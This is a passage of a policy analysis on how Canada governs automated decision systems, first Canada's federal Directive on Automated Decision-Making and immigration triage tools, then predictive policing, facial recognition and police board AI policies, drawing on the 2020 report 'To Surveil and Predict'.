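The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019, six months after *Bots at the Gate* came out, but officials were working on it before the report was published. The GCcollab wiki lists a first draft from 2018, and Gill and Molnar analysed Treasury Board drafts in their report. Work on the underlying ideas probably began earlier. According to a 21 November entry in the version history of a federal white paper, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Government of Canada*, its writers had removed a risk test because it belonged in a directive. The entry has no year, but it is most likely from 2017, since a draft directive existed in 2018.

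The report could still have influenced the final text, because the Ottawa meetings that Lowenstein and McKenzie describe took place in September 2018, before the rules were finished. To show an effect, someone would have to compare the drafts from before and after those meetings, or find an official who remembered making a change because of them. IRCC says that it helped the Treasury Board Secretariat develop the Directive, but its account does not mention the report. Gill and Molnar seem to have backed a reform already under way and explained publicly why it mattered. The government did not adopt their more distinctive demands, for a freeze and an independent body.

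### Whether sorting is part of deciding

The Directive can apply to triage, although IRCC's emphasis on refusals can make triage sound like office administration that happens before the real decision. The Government of Canada scope guide lists "machine-defined" triage by complexity among the uses the Directive covers, and says the Directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. The Directive does not cover sorting by a fixed legal rule that needs no judgment, such as age or province of residence.

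The distinction makes sense because an age limit comes from the law and requires no judgment from the official applying it. But someone has to choose which facts make an application complex, and that choice can affect how long the applicant waits and how closely an officer looks at her file. IRCC accepts the point in practice, since it says it completes impact assessments for all automated systems that support officers' decisions.

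The same guide weakens the department's argument about Chinook, because under it the Directive can cover software without AI if the software presents information from several sources to an officer. Whether the Directive covers Chinook would therefore depend on what the program does with an applicant's information and when IRCC built or significantly changed it.

### Whether an officer's final say is enough

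An officer can correct a tool's bad result only if she considers the case independently. IRCC tries to ensure this through training. In a published assessment of a triage tool that uses only rules written by staff, IRCC (2023) says it trains officers "to not let the triage results influence their decisions". For its other tools, the department teaches officers that an application the software has not approved may still deserve approval.

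These instructions are right, and they show that the department takes the risk seriously. People often find it hard to ignore something they have already seen, especially when they have many files to process. IRCC could test the effect by hiding the triage result from randomly chosen officers and comparing their refusal rates with those of officers who see it. Its February 2026 note contains no such comparison, and no approval, refusal or error rates for any tool.

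The Federal Court has emphasized the officer's role. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of his work permit partly because the officer had used Chinook. The judge accepted that artificial intelligence (AI) had assembled some of the material, although IRCC says Chinook contains no AI. But he found the use of AI irrelevant, because an officer had made the decision and the court's task was to judge whether that decision was fair and reasonable.

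This reasoning works well when a tool's mistake appears in the officer's reasons, where a judge can see it, but badly when the sorting has made an officer more sceptical, because she may give reasons that are acceptable on paper without mentioning the sorting. An applicant would need internal records or statistics to show what had happened, and few people refused a visitor visa can afford to look for them. This may partly explain the difficulty described in *Fair process*, the 2025 thesis on how courts review automated immigration decisions.

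### Internal rules or an independent regulator

There is a reasonable case for leaving oversight to the government. Its officials know the systems, the Treasury Board can revise the Directive faster than Parliament can amend a law, and departments have to publish their assessments, which critics can then read. IRCC says it has published more assessments than any other federal body. It also posted the outside expert review of one of its work-permit tools and an analysis of how that tool might affect different groups.

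The weakness is that the government checks itself at each stage. The department that wants the system answers the questionnaire that sets its impact level. A government board considers requests for exceptions. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board decides the consequences. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat text, the government keeps the right to let outsiders audit proprietary software, but the text gives applicants and researchers no right to demand an audit. People can use existing appeals, which for many immigration applicants means judicial review of a single refusal.

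Courts alone cannot provide enough oversight, because they see only the cases that someone brings. An applicant whom a model wrongly left in the slow queue may eventually get her visa and have nothing to challenge. A regulator could examine thousands of files and find out whether people like her usually wait longer. The regulator would cost money and might duplicate some of the Treasury Board's work, but it could start with the systems that affect people most and leave the Directive in place for the rest.

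In its national AI strategy, the government promises legislation over the next five years, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026). For now, applicants who suspect that a triage model has treated them unfairly have no independent body whose specific job is to investigate.

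## Policing: what the 2020 report found and how police and governments responded

Robertson and colleagues divided police software into three categories. Location-focused systems forecast where and when crimes are likely, and Vancouver's police had one for break-ins. Person-focused systems estimate which people may commit a crime or become victims, and the main Canadian case was a laboratory in Saskatoon that focused first on missing children. The third category, algorithmic surveillance, includes licence-plate readers, facial recognition and social media monitoring. Surveillance tools were already common in 2020, but the team could confirm predictive software in use or development at only two forces, Vancouver's and Saskatoon's.

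### Vancouver's forecasts of break-ins

Vancouver's police force developed its forecasting system, GeoDASH, with academic researchers and Latitude Geographics, a mapping company. The name GeoDASH properly refers to the map on which officers see the forecasts, but Robertson and colleagues also use it for the forecasting software.

The software uses the type of crime, map coordinates, date and time of each past break-in. For every two-hour period of the day, it picks the six places where a break-in is most likely, three of them squares with 100-metre sides and three with 500-metre sides. This produces 72 forecasts a day. Officers in marked cars then patrol those places, and the force may also ask neighbourhood watch groups to be alert.

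The police case for predictive software is that a force has a limited number of cars and should send them where they can prevent the most crime. A visible patrol may deter a thief, which is better for everyone than an arrest after the break-in. In the Vancouver Police Department's *Vancouver police adopt new technology to predict property crime* (2017), Adam Palmer, then the chief, called the software "one more tool" to supplement traditional methods.

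The force also tried to limit bias. Ryan Prox, the special constable in charge of its crime analytics, told the 2020 team that he used only crimes reported by the public, to avoid even the appearance of police bias in the data. These make up about 90 per cent of property-crime records, so he lost little by excluding the rest. He also excluded the Downtown Eastside, a poor neighbourhood with a long history of heavy policing. If a forecast falls there, the software replaces it with the next most likely place. Staff check whether the forecasts send officers too often to other sensitive areas, and had found no such pattern by 2019. The Tyee (2020) called the force an early adopter of both the technology and the safeguards.

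Excluding a neighbourhood means its residents lose whatever protection the extra patrols provide, but it prevents the software from increasing the number of officers there, which was the more pressing concern.

Prox said the force trains officers not to use a forecast as grounds for a street check, in which police stop someone and record their details. This rule is sound, but nobody has shown that it works. During the pilot, the force tried to measure whether street checks were more frequent inside the forecast squares, but there were too few checks to tell. An internal document told patrols to watch for "persons of interest" and known offenders entering the area. An officer who stops a man she recognises can cite his record as her reason, even though she was there only because of the forecast.

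### What the Vancouver pilot measured

The force tested the software on residential break-ins from 1 April to 30 September 2016. It compared each month's total with the average for the same month in the previous four years. The largest drop was 27 per cent, in June.

That figure is for the best month of six, and the force's announcement does not give the change over the whole pilot. A company news release carried by BC Technology gives the drop as up to 27 per cent "in some areas" and adds that the pilot concentrated on the part of the city south of Broadway.

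Even a large drop in break-ins over all six months would not show that the software caused it. Police might have arrested a few prolific burglars, or the earlier years might have been unusually bad. Extra patrols might also have worked just as well if experienced officers had chosen the streets. To separate these explanations, the force would have needed to compare the results with similar areas that did not use the forecasts, ideally chosen at random.

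The research organisation RAND ran a test of that kind in Shreveport, Louisiana. Areas where police used the forecasts did not do meaningfully better on property crime than comparable areas without them, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Shreveport's police had built their own statistical model, so the result does not prove that Vancouver's software failed, but it is a good reason not to rely on a before-and-after comparison.

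BC Technology also reports that the police chief said the system was up to 80 per cent accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the force counted a correct forecast, because a forecast for a 500-metre square covers 25 times the area of one for a 100-metre square and is much more likely to be right. *Predictive crime mapping*, a study based on Vancouver police data, found that a statistical model could predict break-ins at homes and businesses. But accurate predictions don't show that the system prevents crime. If a patrol scares off a burglar, the forecast will look wrong even though it helped prevent a break-in.

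### Saskatchewan's search for children at risk

The Saskatchewan Police Predictive Analytics Lab opened in November 2015 at Saskatoon's police headquarters. The city's police ran it with the provincial government and the University of Saskatchewan. Its first project concerned children and young people who might go missing, so the work was closer to child protection than to the systems American police have used to identify likely offenders.

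Jeff Bent, a deputy chief in Saskatoon, told a magazine published by the RCMP, the federal police, that officers had to start recognising what predictive analytics could do. Another deputy chief, Bernie Pannell, told the radio station CJME that much police information went unused in filed reports. The police would have a strong argument for using those files if they could help someone reach a child before she ran away.

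According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Predictive analytics*, researchers looked for common factors in past cases, using police data from which staff had removed personal identifiers. They began building a model to identify children at risk. Social service agencies tested the model on their own records and sent back comments, so they did not have to give those records to the police.

The concern is the lab's plan to work next on repeat and violent offenders, domestic violence, opioids, and people with mental illness who come into conflict with the law. A high score might get a missing-child case referred to a social worker, but it might subject a repeat offender to more police attention. The Black Legal Action Centre asked the 2020 team who defines "at risk", and what idea of a good citizen the definition assumes.

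One solution would be to keep such work outside the police. A representative of the lab said it could equally have been an independent "Community Solutions Lab", given enough money and secure facilities. Vancouver's Prox was much more critical of forecasting crime by individuals, which he called "too high risk" and ethically reprehensible. Chicago's police had gone furthest with this kind of forecasting, using a list that scored people from 0 to 500 on their chance of being involved in a shooting. They abandoned the list in January 2020, partly because the model was unreliable.

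The University of Saskatchewan's *Missing Person Project* describes three classes of missing person (intentional, unintentional and forced) and mentions a framework for evaluating the work but gives no results, so nobody outside the lab can tell whether the model helped find a child or kept one from leaving home. It is also unclear whether the lab still operates.

### Plates, faces and social media

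Licence-plate readers are cameras, on police cars or beside roads, that read each passing plate and compare it with a list. Police in seven provinces were using them by 2020. Robertson and colleagues accept that an officer might rely on a match with a suspended licence when deciding whether to stop someone, because the match concerns a particular car. They worry that the cameras can also build a record of where everyone else has driven. British Columbia's privacy commissioner had already made Victoria's police change their system to comply with provincial law.

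The Calgary and Toronto police used facial recognition software from NEC to compare pictures of unknown suspects with mug shots they had on file. Both said they treated a match as an investigative lead, not proof of identity. Toronto's force bought its system for $451,718 in March 2018, but the public did not learn of it until May 2019.

Clearview AI, an American company, offered a much wider search. It had copied about 3 billion pictures from the internet, so its database could include people who had never had contact with the police. The RCMP, officers in Calgary and Edmonton, and at least seven Ontario forces used or tested its service. Some forces initially denied this, apparently because managers did not know what their officers were doing. Three months after signing a contract with the company, the RCMP denied using facial recognition.

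The RCMP also monitored social media under a program called Project Wide Awake, partly to predict crimes. In April 2020 it asked suppliers for software that could search social networks, blogs and hidden parts of the internet. By then, Calgary's police had given up similar software. An officer said it had become less useful after Facebook, Twitter and other platforms cut off the software companies' access to their data.

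### What Calgary and Toronto had bought

Calgary's police bought a licence from the American data company Palantir for $1.4 million at the end of 2012. They used its software to search their records together and find links between people, places, vehicles and incidents. The records covered victims and witnesses, and some listed suspects' religion. Police then transferred the links to an IBM program that ranked the central figures in a network.

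Robertson and colleagues accept that Calgary police were not using Palantir's predictive features. But linking records can do harm even without prediction. In a 2014 draft privacy assessment, the force warned that the system might falsely link innocent people to criminal organisations. It also proposed a special body to oversee the data, but that body was not operating when the researchers interviewed a Calgary officer in 2019. A more general committee reviewed changes to the force's systems.

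The evidence from Toronto is contradictory. Its police had worked since at least 2016 with Environics Analytics, a firm that mainly analyses data for marketing. An Environics executive wrote that a model used past crime, age, income and housing to predict crime in each area, and that the police used it to help decide how many officers to assign there for the next year. A law enforcement representative told the researchers that Toronto did not do algorithmic prediction and used its IBM software only for reports and statistics. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as prediction. A yearly staffing model is less intrusive than a forecast for the next two hours, but it can still direct officers to poor neighbourhoods.

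### The private chat finding

The most serious allegation in the 2020 report is that the Ontario Provincial Police and Waterloo's regional police may have unlawfully intercepted private conversations. They had access to software called the ICAC Child On-line Protection System, which supports investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. It appeared to copy messages from online chat rooms, including password-protected rooms with only two or three people, into a searchable database. The two forces reportedly used it without a warrant.

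Intercepting private communications without lawful authority is a crime in Canada, and police normally need a judge's approval to do it. In one Ontario case, a prosecutor reportedly conceded that the technique was an interception but planned to argue that the chats were open to anyone. Robertson and colleagues reject that argument for password-protected chat rooms. The prosecution later dropped the case, so no judge ruled on the question.

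The team learned of the software in an informal consultation, and none of the records it obtained mentioned the provincial force using it. The finding is therefore good grounds for an investigation, but it does not establish that either force broke the law. The software serves about as strong a purpose as police can have, but that is also a reason to seek a warrant, since a judge would probably take the request seriously.

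### The recommendations

Robertson and colleagues made 20 recommendations and called seven of them urgent. The central one is a moratorium on police software that processes large sets of historical police data. It would last until a judge-led national inquiry had examined whether police can use such data without discriminating. Governments would also suspend any other tool, starting with facial recognition, until it met three conditions: independent tests show that it is reliable, police need it for the task, and its benefits justify the harm to people's rights.

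The other urgent measures would apply more widely:

- Police would immediately disclose every algorithmic tool they use, develop or buy.
- Provinces would issue binding directives requiring impact assessments, independent scientific tests and annual public reports.
- Police would not detain or arrest anyone on the basis of a forecast.
- Police would need a judge's approval before using algorithmic surveillance at public gatherings or online.
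- Governments and police would consult outside experts, including people from the communities that policing affects most.

The moratorium's main weakness is that it would have stopped both GeoDASH and the missing-children model, because both use historic police data. An inquiry can take years, and these tools differ greatly in what they do and whom they might harm. However, a pause on police use need not stop independent researchers from testing a model on old records, and Vancouver and Saskatoon lacked such tests. The case for pausing use before an inquiry is much stronger for facial recognition searches of the whole internet, where a mistake can lead to the wrong person's arrest.

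No Canadian government seems to have imposed the moratorium or called the inquiry. The House of Commons ethics committee came closest in October 2022, when it recommended a federal moratorium on facial recognition by police and industry unless they consulted the privacy commissioner or had a judge's approval. Khoo, who wrote the 2020 report with two others, testified before the committee. Its recommendation was narrower than hers and did not bind the government.

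### Why the federal Directive does not cover most police

The Directive comes from the Treasury Board, which can give orders only to federal bodies. Provinces can establish police forces, and many have delegated local policing to cities. The Directive therefore requires a federal department to publish an impact assessment for software that sorts visa applications, but does not require Vancouver's police to publish one for software that directs patrols.

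The RCMP is a federal force that also serves as the local police in much of the country, so both levels of government can regulate it. But the Directive deals with administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a benefit, and fits police investigations poorly. Robertson and colleagues noted in 2020 that no Canadian measure on AI and human rights specifically addressed algorithmic policing, so they asked the provinces to issue their own directives.

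### Rules made by police boards

In Ontario, governing police use of AI has been left to police boards, the civilian bodies that oversee local forces. The province has no framework for it, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*.

The Toronto Police Services Board approved its AI policy on 28 February 2022 and amended it in January 2024. The policy covers new AI tools, enhanced ones, and new uses of tools already approved, according to the Toronto Police Service's *Artificial Intelligence*. The force must also publish a current list of the AI tools it uses, and people can send the board concerns about those tools, according to the board's *Concerns pertaining to Artificial Intelligence technologies used by the Service*. An adviser to the board told members of parliament that any tool using facial recognition counts as high-risk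 and needs considerable review before adoption and at least two years of follow-up, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

This meets part of the demand for disclosure and assessment. But it lets police adopt risky tools after a review, whereas "To Surveil and Predict" called for a halt until an inquiry had reported. The force also makes the first risk assessment itself. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, complained that the draft policy's risk categories were imprecise and that some criteria were placed too low on the scale.

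Experts affiliated with the Citizen Lab and with LEAF, a women's legal organisation, took part in the Toronto consultation. Their December 2021 letter, LEAF's *Submission to the Toronto Police Services Board’s Use of New Artificial Intelligence* (2021), urged the board to put precaution, equality, privacy and transparency at the centre of the policy. The letter put the lab's argument before the board, but it is not evidence that the board changed the policy as a result.

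Other Ontario police boards followed with their own AI policies. Durham's took effect in October 2024 and covers software that aids or replaces human decisions, including predictive analytics, according to the Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026), approved in February 2026, cites Ontario's general policing statute as its authority. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* uses moderate, high and critical levels of risk. London's board drew on the policies of York, Peel and Toronto, and any influence of the 2020 report on London is at best indirect.

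Local rules can suit local conditions, and a police board can act faster than a legislature. But a person's protection then depends on where she lives, and small boards may lack the expertise to question a supplier. A provincial directive would set a minimum standard for all boards.

### Rulings on facial recognition

Privacy commissioners have done more than legislators to limit facial recognition. In February 2021 the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that Clearview AI had broken privacy law by collecting people's images without consent. In June the federal commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by using those images. The RCMP denied that it had to check whether a supplier had gathered its data lawfully, but agreed to the commissioner's recommendations. It set up the National Technology Onboarding Program to examine new tools before officers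 use them.

These results match what Robertson and colleagues wanted, but the report did not prompt them. The commissioners were already investigating in February 2020, after press reports about Clearview and seven months before the report was published. The RCMP's program also resulted from the Clearview affair.

In May 2022 the federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners issued joint guidance telling police to make sure they have legal authority for facial recognition and that each use is necessary and proportionate. They also asked for legislation setting out when police may use it. Necessity and proportionality are long-standing tests in privacy law, so their appearance in both the 2020 report and the guidance is weak evidence that the report had influence. The guidance does not replace a statute, and no national law specific to police facial recognition seems to have followed.

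### Systems in use in 2025 and 2026

Police have expanded their use of surveillance tools. York and Peel police began using a shared facial recognition system for mug shots in 2024. In December 2025, Edmonton police began a trial of body cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon, which supplied the cameras, had ruled out facial recognition on its body cameras in 2019. Unlike a mug-shot search, which starts with a picture from an investigation, these cameras can check anyone who walks past an officer.

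Vancouver's police still use GeoDASH, but it is unclear whether they still use the break-in forecasts, which are only one of the programs that can run on the map. In *Empowering Vancouver Police*, an undated page by Esri Canada, one of GeoDASH's suppliers, a patrol sergeant says she uses the system to decide where to send her officers. Another supplier, VertiGIS, describes "priority patrol zones" on the map that turn yellow when they need more patrols and flash red when officers have stayed away too long. Commanders could set up such zones without machine learning.

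In June 2026 the Vancouver police announced new tools that they called the "future of policing", according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver police announce Canadian first as they unveil new tech* (2026). The tools include licence-plate recognition and six drones for responding to calls, according to Global News' *Drones, licence plate recognition, part of Vancouver police's new tech* (2026). The plate readers meet the 2020 report's definition of algorithmic surveillance. A drone that only sends live video to an officer does not, but it would if the police added software to identify people in the video.
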